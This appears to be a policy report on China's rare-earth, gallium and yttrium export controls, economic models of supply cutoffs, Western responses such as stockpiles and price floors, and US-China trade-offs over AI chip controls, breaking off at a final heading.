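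*Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) reports that by July, Japanese companies were warning of shortages in their filings and the effects had started to spread to the wider economy. In October, Japanese officials told Washington that Japan was "months" from running out of yttrium and asked for help persuading China to relent. According to *Japan is Just “Months” Away From Running Out of a Critical Rare* (Bleeker, 2026), China defended its restrictions the next day, citing concern about Japanese "remilitarization".

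Yttrium matters to AI mainly through chipmaking equipment. Some machines etch wafers in a chamber filled with corrosive plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma would also erode the chamber walls and shed particles onto the wafer, so manufacturers coat the walls with yttrium oxide, which resists it. Japan is a major producer of these machines. The April rule covers yttrium oxide. Notice 61, one of the suspended October rules, lists yttrium metal and yttrium targets but not the oxide, so the suspension gives these manufacturers no relief.

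The United States has had difficulty getting yttrium too. It has no fully commercial plant to separate or refine yttrium, and its imports of the oxide fell to zero in May and June 2026. Bleeker reports that 29 more tonnes received approval for July. On 17 November the high-purity oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America, roughly 185 times the Chinese price of $9, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). The gap is far wider than for dysprosium or terbium. Mines worldwide produced 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium, measured as oxide, in 2025, so the high price reflects a lack of access to Chinese refineries rather than a global shortage.

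The April licensing also covers scandium. Its main use in chips is in the radio filters of phones, so a shortage would affect phones before AI processors.

Japanese manufacturers have coped for much longer than carmakers did in 2025. Eleven months after exports collapsed, officials still spoke of yttrium running out as something in the future. Japan had been preparing since its 2010 dispute with China, and some material kept arriving. But if nothing replaces the missing imports, stocks only delay a stoppage. Officials and trading executives warned in October that car, defence and chip production could suffer within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea could then have to wait for Japanese machines and spare parts, even if China still approved those factories' own yttrium purchases.

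## Economic models of a sudden loss of supply

The car plants that closed in 2025 lacked magnets worth a tiny part of a car's price. Economists' estimates of what a longer and more complete cutoff would cost range from under a billion dollars to several trillion for different minerals. Most of the gap comes from differences in what economists measure and how easily they assume users can replace the missing material.

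### Why a cheap input can stop production

A carmaker with only 70% of the steering motors it needs can finish 70% of its cars, no matter how little each motor costs. Its workers and machines stand idle, so it loses the value of the missing cars, not just the missing motors.

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) compares a sudden loss of supply with one the economy has had time to adjust to, using the example of integrated circuits, a market worth about $500 billion a year. If circuits become 5% harder to make and everyone can adjust, the economy loses about 5% of what it spends on them, or $25 billion. If 5% of the circuits disappear and nobody can replace them, manufacturers cannot make 5% of the goods that contain circuits. All goods containing circuits are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion.

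The long-run rule that the loss is proportional to the input's cost is a version of a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. It works badly for sudden failures. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, pointed out that electricity is only about 4% of the economy, so the rule implies that losing 80% of it would reduce output by no more than about 3%.

### A 30% cut in an input worth 0.1% of the price

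Suppose a mineral makes up 0.1% of a product's price and its supply falls by 30%. Under the cost-share rule, output falls by 30% of 0.1%, or 0.03%. If nothing can replace the mineral, output falls by 30%, a thousand times as much.

Real cases lie between the two, depending on the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 10% rise in the mineral's relative price leads producers to use about 1% less of it per unit of output. At zero they cannot use less at any price. A standard production function, which Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use for natural gas, gives the output that remains:

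Y = (s × q^r + 1 − s)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is output as a fraction of its earlier level, s is the input's original cost share, q is the fraction of supply left and σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, r is −9 and 0.7⁻⁹ is about 24.8. The bracket is therefore 0.001 × 24.8 + 0.999 = 1.0238. Raised to the power of −1/9, this is 0.9974, so output falls by 0.26%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output | Price of the input, relative to before |
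|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 0.26% | 34 times |
| 0.05 | 3.3% | 650 times |
| 0 | 30% | 1,000 times |

Even slight substitution prevents most of the loss, but the result is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution when it is near zero. At an elasticity of 0.02, output would fall by 19%. Nobody can measure elasticities that precisely, especially for a cutoff larger than any in the data.

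Elasticities also rise with time. Elliott and Jackson cite research that finds firms can hardly replace one input with another within a quarter, but can do so to some extent within a year. A mineral can therefore start near the bottom row of the table in the first weeks of a cutoff and move closer to the top over a few years.

### A Chinese ban on gallium and germanium

*Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (USGS, 2024) presents the most detailed model of a supply cutoff relevant to chips. It assumes that China stops all net exports of both metals to every country for a year.

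The model first calculates how much metal would be left outside China and at what price, allowing for stocks, spare capacity and the response of buyers and producers to higher prices. It estimates that the supply of by-product metals responds weakly in the short run, with a 10% price rise increasing the supply of gallium by only about 4% and of germanium by about 7%. The model then cuts American industries' use of the metal and finds the pattern of output across 405 industry groups that is closest to the one before the ban.

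| Result of a complete one-year ban | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in quantity available outside China | 39.5% | 5.5% |
| Price outside China, relative to before | Over 2.5 times | 1.26 times |
| Loss of American GDP | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Range of estimates | $1.7 to $8.2 billion | $0.01 to $1.1 billion |

A ban on both metals would cost $3.4 billion. The loss from germanium is smaller mainly because other countries had larger stocks and more production. Stocks alone could have offset a ban on up to 58% of China's germanium exports.

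Only about 6% of the gallium loss comes from higher prices. The rest comes from lost output, because the model assumes that the part of the chip industry that uses gallium shrinks by the same percentage as its gallium supply. This is close to applying the no-substitution rule to gallium's first users. Chipmakers bear nearly half the total loss, and many other industries, including some that buy their chips, bear the rest.

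The baseline probably overestimates new supply. Its elasticities imply that spare plants outside China would replace about 46% of the gallium the rest of the world had been using. But production of new gallium outside China was only about 9 tonnes in 2025, even though European prices more than quadrupled after China's actual controls. The USGS also assumes that users can substitute one form of gallium for another, although few plants can purify it for chips.

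The model's larger omission for AI is chips and finished devices that foreign factories could no longer make, because it covers only metals, compounds and wafers that enter the United States. If a ban stopped a Taiwanese factory from making power converters for American servers, the $3.1 billion would not include that loss. GDP is also a poor measure of delay to one industry. The gallium loss is about 0.013% of American GDP, which would be hard to notice in national statistics even if the shortage held up a large share of new data centres.

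### Estimates for 84 minerals

The USGS later extended the method to help decide which minerals belong on the official U.S. list of critical minerals. In *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals*, Nassar, Pineault and colleagues (2025) modelled more than 1,200 cutoffs, each stopping one country's supply of one mineral to the United States for a year. The table gives the loss if a cutoff happens, without adjusting for how likely it is.

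| Mineral | Country that cuts off supply | Loss of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium | South Africa | $64 billion |
| Samarium | China | $4.5 billion |
| Terbium | China | $1.8 billion |
| Dysprosium | China | $1.6 billion |
| Gallium | China | $1.4 billion |
| Refined copper | Chile | $0.9 billion |
| Germanium | China | $0.8 billion |
| Neodymium | China | $0.4 billion |

In the study, a cutoff of rhodium, a metal used in catalytic converters, causes by far the largest loss but has only about a 4% chance of happening. The loss from a neodymium cutoff is small because companies outside China now refine light rare earths, but dysprosium and terbium have no such alternative.

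The new estimate of the gallium loss is less than half the earlier one, while the germanium estimate has doubled. The gallium figure may be lower partly because the new model assumes that only shipments to the United States stop, so American buyers can draw metal away from other countries. The germanium figure may be higher because the new model includes stocks in the response of demand to price instead of subtracting them from the shortage. Differences this large between studies by the same agency show how much the estimates depend on model design.

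The results also fit poorly with what happened in 2025. In the model, makers of audio and video equipment suffer the largest loss from a dysprosium cutoff, at $638 million, compared with only $63 million for makers of light trucks and utility vehicles. In reality, Ford's Explorer plant was among the first to close. The model spreads a shortage over a year and lets output settle into a new pattern, so it can miss a week-long factory shutdown caused by one missing part. Its data are also from 2023, when hardly anyone was building humanoid robots.

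Nassar and colleagues warn that adding up the rows would not give the cost of losing several minerals at once. A factory that has already stopped for lack of dysprosium loses nothing more when terbium runs out. But cutting off several minerals together could remove the substitutes that users would have turned to.

### The IEA's 6.5 trillion dollars

The largest estimate, from the IEA, is that China's October 2025 rare earth rules, if fully applied, could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. A complete halt to trade in battery-grade graphite would put over $300 billion at risk.

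These figures are the value of goods made using the materials, not forecasts of lost output. If a $40,000 car contains one small rare earth magnet, the whole $40,000 is included. The figures show roughly the most output that a complete and lasting cutoff could stop if users had no stocks or substitutes.

The 2025 magnet shortage shows that actual losses can fall far below this ceiling. From April to June, China exported only about half its usual quantity of magnets. If production had fallen in the same proportion, the loss would have been about $800 billion, half of one quarter's share of the $6.5 trillion. The comparison is rough because the October rules covered more products than the April ones. But the known stoppages were at individual plants, some for only about a week, and nothing suggests a loss close to that size.

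### Why the estimates differ so much

The IEA's rare earth figure is about 4,000 times the USGS's modelled American loss from a dysprosium cutoff, partly because the two measure different things. The IEA counts the full sale value of goods in every country except China, while the USGS counts US GDP, which excludes the cost of parts and materials bought from other firms. The IEA figure also covers many rare earths at once.

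Different assumptions about shortages account for much of the remaining difference between the estimates. The IEA figure allows for no spare supply, so every exposed product counts in full. The USGS reduces the shortage by whatever other producers can make within a year. Stocks matter most in a short cutoff. Three months' stock would prevent any loss in a three-month cutoff but would cover only a quarter of the need in a year-long one. In the longer cutoff, production could continue until the stock ran out and then stop abruptly, which a yearly average doesn't show.

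The models also differ in how far losses pass down the supply chain. In the gallium model, the total loss is about twice the chip industry's own loss. In Elliott and Jackson's example, the short-run loss is ten times the value of the missing circuits, because production of everything that contains a circuit falls in proportion to the shortage. An AI server is closer to their example, since it can't run if it lacks a small power converter. But a server maker may be able to redesign the board around a silicon converter, which would reduce the loss over time.

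### A test: Germany without Russian gas

Russia's gas cutoff in 2022 provided a rare and good test of such forecasts. Germany had bought about 55% of its gas from Russia. *What if?*, by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, predicted that losing Russian energy would cost Germany 0.5% to 3% of GDP. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%, and the head of the chemical company BASF warned that the economy could be destroyed.

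The disagreement was largely about substitution. Gas made up about 1% of German spending. For a 20% cut in gas, the formula above gives an output loss of 20% if the elasticity is zero, 2.7% if it is 0.05 and 0.2% if it is one. The 2022 appendix to *What if?* cites an average short-run elasticity of about 0.18 for natural gas, but the forecasters also tested much lower values because ordinary price changes are a poor guide to the effects of a cutoff.

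Russia reduced the flow through its main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped it at the end of August. German gas use fell by about 20% between July 2022 and March 2023 compared with earlier years. GDP still grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial output fell only slightly. Moll and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original forecast, found no sign that the losses spread through the rest of industry. Companies bought gas from other countries, and some imported ammonia and other gas-intensive products instead of making them.

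The outcome rules out anything like a one-for-one fall in output. It is weaker evidence for the exact forecast, because nobody knows how much Germany would have grown with Russian gas. Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*, argues that the original estimates were strongly biased towards small effects. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, thinks the forecasters were right, but partly because the government let high prices encourage people to save gas. He adds that the shock may have been major for BASF but not for the economy. A gallium cutoff could similarly ruin a wafer maker while barely affecting GDP.

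Germany also had advantages that a buyer of heavy rare earths would lack. Norway and the United States had gas to sell, while almost nobody outside China refines dysprosium. German firms could import ammonia instead of gas, but China's suspended October rules would cover both rare earth magnets and many parts that contain them. German households could turn down their heating and leave more gas for industry. The nearest equivalent for dysprosium would be loudspeaker and headphone makers going without it, which would free some metal, but less directly, because magnets come in fixed shapes.

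Japan's 2011 earthquake is a less comforting precedent. Research that Elliott and Jackson cite found that damage within the affected region reduced national growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, but that the total reduction was about 0.47 points because firms elsewhere lost suppliers and customers. The earthquake and China's April 2025 rule both came without warning, whereas Russia reduced its gas supplies in stages.

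### What users could afford to pay

Minerals can be a large part of the cost of a component and still a very small part of the final product. The IEA gives these shares:

| Material | Share of a component's cost or price | Share of the final product |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | About 40% of a permanent magnet | Under 1% of a car |
| Battery minerals | About 25% of a battery cell | About 3% of an electric car |
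| Copper | 10 to 15% of a transformer or power cable | About 2% of a data centre, by the earlier estimate |

Tripling rare earth prices adds only about 0.1% to the price of a car, so the metals must account for about 0.05% of the price, or $20 in a $40,000 car. If rare earth prices rose a hundredfold, the car would cost about 5% more. Most carmakers would rather pay that than close a plant. But a tripling of rare earth prices would raise a magnet maker's costs by about 80%, and it would need customers willing to cover the increase.

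Final users can therefore pay far more for minerals than they do now, if any are for sale. Yttrium, for example, has cost about 185 times as much in North America as in China.

Even when high bids bring in no new metal, they can reduce the damage by moving the remaining supply to the users who value it most. Suppose a third of dysprosium goes into products that generate only 5% of the value of everything made with it. If a third of the supply disappeared and those users gave up their share, the loss would be 5% of that value rather than 33%. Elliott and Jackson call this reallocation the medium run. AI companies would probably be among the winning bidders. But reallocation works only if the metal can be resold, and a company whose Chinese export licence names it as the user may not be free to sell its spare dysprosium.

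## How fast new supply, stockpiles and substitutes reduce dependence

Selling scarce metal to the buyers who value it most reduces the damage from a cutoff, but buyers still depend on the same supplier. To escape that dependence, they need other suppliers, stocks of their own, or products that use less of the metal.

Refining has become less concentrated only for rare earths. China's share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA projects 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on time. Refining outside China would then be nearly three times its present size. But dysprosium and terbium made up less than 4% of the magnet rare earths supplied in 2024, so China's overall share could fall to 70% even if it still refined the world's entire supply of both.

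New mines outside China are also set to produce more ore than planned plants there can use. Planned refineries could process only about two-thirds of the mines' 2035 output, and planned magnet factories could use only one-third. Ore without a local refinery tends to go to China. Until 2022, MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, earned over 95% of its revenue from concentrate, and a Chinese trading company sold most of that concentrate to Chinese refiners.

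### A guaranteed price for MP Materials

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed a contract with MP Materials that goes much further than its earlier support for mining companies. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) describe the terms in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*.

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Price floor | $110 per kilogram of NdPr for ten years |
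| Purchase guarantee | 7,000 tonnes of magnets a year for ten years |
| Shares | $400 million for a stake of about 15% |
| Loan | $150 million over 12 years for heavy rare earth separation |
| Profit sharing | The government gets the first $30 million of yearly earnings above $140 million, and half of earnings above $170 million |

The price floor works as a contract for difference. MP sells its NdPr at the market price, and the government pays the difference if that price is below $110 a kilogram. At the 2025 average of $69, the government would pay $41. The guarantee also covers material that MP stores or makes into magnets, so the company doesn't have to sell into a weak market to get paid.

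MP Materials (2026) recorded $42.3 million of income from the government's price floor in the first quarter of 2026. The market price then rose. *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) reports that in November the company expected to sell about 1,000 tonnes in the fourth quarter at around $100 a kilogram and to receive about $8 a kilogram from the government, or only about $8 million in total.

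The floor protects MP if Chinese producers cut their prices, but the government then pays more. If NdPr fell to $50 a kilogram and MP produced the 6,500 tonnes a year it could make after its planned expansion, the government would owe about $390 million a year. A competitor without a floor would bear the loss itself. Kannan and colleagues therefore see the contract as a barrier to new entrants, although MP's competitors publicly supported it.

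The price floor is also generous, since MP hopes to bring its production costs down to $40 a kilogram, which would leave a margin of $70. Profit sharing would return some of this to the government, which would receive $95 million if MP earned $300 million in a year before interest, tax and depreciation.

A price floor doesn't guarantee sales, so the department also promised to buy all the magnets from a plant that MP had yet to build. Two banks committed to lend $1 billion for its construction. By November 2026, other customers wanted more magnets than the plant will be able to make.

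Grants are cheaper than price support but give less protection. For a typical rare earth refinery outside China, the IEA estimates that price support would raise the rate of return by 2.4 percentage points and cost a government about $18 million a year. A construction grant would raise it by 1.3 points for $3.5 million a year, so each point would cost a little over a third as much. But a grant can't keep a plant open once prices collapse. The Idaho cobalt mine that Jervois idled in 2023 had grant support from the Department of Defense.

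### Money promised and plants opened

Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, though the IEA says they have paid out considerably less. The IEA estimates that building magnet rare earth supply chains outside the leading producer would take about $60 billion over a decade, so the commitments are substantial even though they cover many minerals.

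Much of the money promised under American programmes still depends on later steps. *Leapfrogging China's Critical Minerals Dominance* (Crebo-Rediker and Khan, 2026) describes the investment in two magnet companies, Vulcan Elements and ReElement. *US DoW's OSC announces $500m loan for Phoenix Tailings* (Mishra, 2026) reports the loan to the company, which extracts rare earths from mining waste. *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry* (Jamasmie, 2026) covers a new stockpile.

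| Programme | Promised support | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vault stockpile | $10 billion loan | Preparing its first loans to manufacturers in October 2026 |
| Vulcan Elements and ReElement | $1.4 billion in loans and shares | 10,000-tonne magnet plant due in 2027 |
| Phoenix Tailings | $500 million loan | Conditional commitment in June 2026 |
| MP Materials, heavy rare earths | $150 million loan | First separation lines running; commercial output due by the end of 2026 |
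| MP Materials, second magnet plant | Ten-year purchase guarantee | Start-up due in late 2028 |

MP's refinery is already producing at scale. It made 1,018 tonnes of NdPr in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier. At that rate, its annual output would be almost 5% of the 2024 world supply. The company also made an unexpected adjusted profit that quarter (Lazenby, 2026, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*).

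Magnets have taken longer. In mid-2025 MP expected its first magnet plant, in Texas, to start production by the end of that year. MP had to pass customer tests before it could sell the magnets, and it planned its first deliveries to General Motors for the last quarter of 2026. It doesn't expect larger volumes until the second half of 2027, because customers have to use up existing supplies and introduce the new magnets one vehicle programme at a time.

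Before 2030, MP and Vulcan could have the capacity to make 20,000 tonnes of magnets a year if they finish their plants. That would exceed the roughly 16,000 tonnes the United States used in 2020, including magnets inside imported goods.

MP Materials may not have enough heavy rare earths for the magnets it plans to make. Even after expansion, ore from its Mountain Pass mine would yield less than 20 tonnes of dysprosium a year, enough for about 350,000 humanoid robots at the earlier midpoint estimate. Kannan and colleagues calculate that MP's planned 10,000 tonnes of magnets would need 50 to 1,000 tonnes of heavy rare earths, depending on the grade. MP plans to make up the difference with ore from other companies and recycled magnets. But most heavy rare earths come from clay deposits, almost all of which are in China and Myanmar.

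### How Project Vault works

A stockpile can help sooner than a new plant if someone fills it before supply is cut off. The United States launched Project Vault in February 2026 to hold minerals for civilian manufacturers. CSIS's *Project Vault* compares it to insurance. A manufacturer chooses the materials and grades it needs, makes a long-term commitment, and pays a fee plus storage and interest costs. Commodity traders buy the metal, mostly with money borrowed from the US Export-Import Bank.

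Manufacturers can withdraw some of the material each year if they replace it, which stops the stock from getting too old to use. In an emergency they can draw on the reserve under conditions agreed in advance. Participants include Boeing and Western Digital, which makes hard disks for data centres (Woolcott, 2026, *Demand-led Reserves*). In September the traders Glencore and Mercuria committed $500 million each.

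The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Project Vault* argues that the programme's aims conflict. Filling the reserve quickly means buying many minerals from China, while supporting new producers means paying more and waiting longer. The choice of minerals also matters. All 60 minerals on the official American list are eligible, but a 60-day supply of copper alone would cost about $4.9 billion, or 40% of the budget, and copper is easy to buy from many countries. A full year of American gallium consumption would cost about $40 million, even at the August 2026 price outside China.

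Finding 19 tonnes of gallium to buy would be harder than paying for it, because that is twice what plants outside China produced in 2025. Defence companies warn that Project Vault could compete with them for scarce materials and raise prices, according to MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026). Stockpiling before a crisis at least spreads this demand over time.

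The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would have a net cost of under $900 million a year for all countries outside the leading supplier. That is less than 2% of the public money committed to critical minerals in 2025. Because this is a yearly net figure, governments or companies would need more money at the start to buy the materials.

### Alliances and shared price floors

A group of countries could also support new refineries by agreeing on a minimum price and taxing imports that cost less. Manufacturers, not taxpayers, would then cover the extra cost. But a carmaker inside the group would pay more for its magnets than a competitor in China, which would put it at a disadvantage unless the group also taxed imports of cars and other finished goods.

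The United States proposed a trading bloc with price floors to 54 countries at a February 2026 meeting, according to Resources for the Future. The United States signed several bilateral agreements and launched FORGE, a forum for joint mineral projects, but the countries did not all reach a major agreement together.

Pax Silica, another American initiative, covers the AI supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with a political declaration, and its early members included Japan, South Korea and Australia. Their industries complement each other, as Australia mines rare earths and Japan makes magnets. The declaration did not itself set a price floor or oblige any member to buy another's metal, so its effect depends on the projects that members pay for.

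### Matching China or bypassing it

Refineries cost more to build and run outside China, which makes it hard for other countries to match its refining capacity. Crebo-Rediker and Khan, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, conclude that the United States cannot out-mine or out-process China. They want more US investment in new materials, recycling and recovering metals from waste, as a supplement to ordinary mines and refineries. Waste sites often need fewer new permits than mines, and motors made without rare earths avoid the rare-earth supply chain entirely.

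When Japan cut off over 90% of America's natural rubber in the Second World War, the government and private companies rapidly built a synthetic rubber industry, but chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber before the war. Niron's iron nitride magnets may be a better guide to how long a new material takes. The University of Minnesota received its first federal grant for the work in 2011, and Niron began building its first large factory in September 2025. Those 14 years are nearly as long as the average mine takes to go from discovery to production.

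The case for conventional plants is that the United States only needs enough supply outside China to keep essential factories running, not enough to match China's output. The IEA argues that a few good projects can make a large difference in small markets such as gallium. China's share of rare earth refining also fell recently because refining grew elsewhere, not because of new magnet materials. Resources for the Future says that using plants in allied countries may reduce the risk sooner than building everything at home, though it would create fewer American jobs.

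Some of the evidence that new methods can pay for themselves is weak. Crebo-Rediker and Khan cite a $500 million recycling project by MP and Apple as proof that private companies can do this without direct government support. But Apple announced its investment within a week after the government's contract with MP. That contract guaranteed MP's prices and made the government its largest shareholder, according to Argus' *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). Vulcan and ReElement also received large public investments.

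Rio Tinto has a stronger example of a new method in production, having produced copper in Arizona in December 2025 with microorganisms that free the metal from rock. It hopes to use the process on waste at old mines that already have permits. The process could ease a copper shortage, but it doesn't provide gallium or dysprosium.

### What AI has contributed

AI's clearest results so far have come from running existing plants. At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, Freeport-McMoRan used a machine-learning model to recommend settings for the mill. McKinsey, which worked on the project, reported that the mill processed about 5% more ore in late 2018 than in the previous quarter. The gain required no new mine or permit. Similar gains would be harder to achieve at a new rare earth refinery, because it has no operating records to train a model on.

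The IEA reports that venture capital is increasingly going to AI tools for finding and extracting minerals, but new mines are taking longer to follow. KoBold Metals, a well-known user of such tools, is developing the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, where the mine is not due to open until the 2030s. Geologists had found copper there before KoBold arrived, so the project is better evidence that AI can help map a deposit than that it can find new ones.

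AI searches for new magnets have mostly produced candidate materials. In 2025 researchers at the University of New Hampshire used AI to collect data on more than 67,000 magnetic compounds, and identified 25 that had not been known to stay magnetic at high temperatures. A motor magnet also has to resist demagnetisation, which depends partly on the size and arrangement of its crystal grains, so researchers have to make and test samples. A factory then has to reproduce the best ones by the tonne. The British company Materials Nexus announced in 2024 that AI had helped it design a rare-earth-free magnet in three months, but that was a laboratory result.

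AI systems have improved greatly since these projects, so the next search may be much faster. Crebo-Rediker and Khan recommend combining AI with automated laboratories that can test many materials at once. That would shorten the search, but not necessarily the manufacturing work, which took Niron years, or customer tests like those MP's magnets had to pass.

### Recycling and deep-sea mining

The IEA expects recycled material to supply nearly 20% of key energy minerals by 2040, up from about 10% today. Recycling meets less of an industry's demand when the industry grows quickly, because there are too few old products to recycle. The magnets from every electric car sold in 2014 could equip fewer than 2% of those sold in 2024. If robot production doubled every year and robots lasted ten years, retired robots would supply about 0.1% of the metal needed for new ones.

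Scrap from factories is available sooner, but recyclers need plants to process it. China has over three-quarters of the world's capacity for the first stage of battery recycling and 90% of the capacity for recovering the metals. Crebo-Rediker and Khan propose a temporary ban on American exports of electronic waste to keep its metals out of Chinese supply chains. The ban would achieve little until the United States had enough plants to recycle the waste.

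Nodules on the Pacific floor contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, but the legal status of deep-sea mining is unsettled. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority governs mining outside national waters, but at the start of 2026 its members still had not agreed on rules for commercial mining. The United States never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American law. In January 2026 the government began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Authority rejects such national permits for international waters, so a company that relied on one could have trouble finding partners and buyers abroad.

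The nodules would do little to relieve the worst chokepoints, because their main metals are not the ones China controls most tightly. Mud near the Japanese island of Minamitorishima is more promising, since it is rich in heavy rare earths and lies in waters where Japan controls the mining rights. A Japanese research ship brought some up from about 6,000 metres in a test in early 2026, but Japan would still need a way to raise the mud cheaply and a refinery to separate the metals.

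### How long a chokepoint could last

Other countries' dependence on China for neodymium and praseodymium could fall considerably by about 2030 if planned magnet plants open on schedule. Reducing dependence for dysprosium and terbium will probably take longer, because buyers need both new refineries and new sources of suitable ore. The times below come from the cases in this and earlier sections. Governments and companies can pursue all five responses at once.

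| Response | Time before it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Days if full; probably a year or more to fill | It runs out |
| Rerouting | About one to five months | The supplier can close the route |
| Redesign | One to three years with known materials; over ten with a new one | Products may be heavier or less efficient |
| Refinery or magnet plant | Two to five years, plus up to a year of customer tests | High costs and the risk of a price collapse |
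| Mine | Two to four years with permits and funding in place; about 16 on average from discovery | Permits, funding and local consent |

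## Mineral controls as a tool for governing AI

As long as buyers depend on Chinese refineries, China's government can trade access to minerals for concessions. Since 2025 it has mostly wanted lower tariffs and fewer American limits on technology, including AI chips. A government that feared AI itself could in principle use the same controls to slow AI development.

### What each side gave

| Date | United States | China |
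|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Lifted new limits on chip-design software; promised licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Sped up licences for rare earth magnets |
| November 2025 | Suspended a rule on affiliates of listed firms; cut some tariffs | Suspended its October rare earth rules and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
| May 2026 | Agreed to joint bodies on trade and investment | Agreed to the same bodies and, by the American account, to address mineral shortages |
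| September 2026 | Extended the truce to 10 January 2027 | Extended the truce to 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026 | Kept the affiliates rule suspended but tightened its chip rules | Kept its October rules and its gallium ban suspended |

The clearest example of this trade began on 30 September 2025, when the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Until then, a listed Chinese firm could often buy American technology through a subsidiary. Nine days later China announced its October rare earth rules. In *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, Baskaran (2025) described them as leverage for the coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. After that meeting, each government suspended its new rules for a year. A year later both extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027,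 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

The United States got less than it first announced. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed mineral controls. By May 2026, the White House said only that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* describes this as a tacit admission that China's licensing is permanent. S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's statements did not mention the commitment.

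### Did minerals change American chip policy?

China's mineral controls most clearly influenced American measures that were only weeks old. The United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China in late May 2025, while carmakers were short of magnets, and lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up magnet licences. It suspended the affiliates rule about six weeks after publishing it.

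The H20 is a less certain case. Nvidia designed this chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that the administration had made the chip part of the deal on magnets. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales, and Lutnick also argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Money may better explain Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a stronger chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

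China's leverage did not prevent the United States from tightening its chip controls again. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences to receive such chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule could matter a great deal, because the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

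American politics explains the timing of the rule better than minerals do. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the rule followed reporting that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also just resigned over an affair with an executive who American intelligence believes is a Chinese spy. The department had promised in early 2025 to replace an older licensing rule on AI chips, then did nothing for well over a year. Fear of losing minerals might explain some of that delay, but so might the administration's internal divisions over chip sales, which Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes.

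Mineral controls therefore seem to have led the United States to reverse some new restrictions and perhaps discouraged it from imposing others, but there is little sign that they loosened the limits on the most advanced chips.

### Where the talks stand after Shenzhen

The Shenzhen summit settled little. China's account of it did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said Beijing had learned to keep its promises step by step, which leaves it something to withhold.

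China's commerce ministry said the new chip rule violated the presidents' understandings and threatened countermeasures. Yet five days after the summit it extended the suspension of its gallium ban to 27 January. It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, which required no new restriction. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told reporters that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further.

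Beijing had retaliated in other ways earlier in the year. In June it added 10 American firms to its export control list (Seth, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, 2026). In August it tightened controls on drones and their components (China Daily, *China hits back at US with countermeasures*, 2026).

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce expires. A new Congress takes office in January, and an analyst quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on high-end AI chips.

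### Weaponized interdependence

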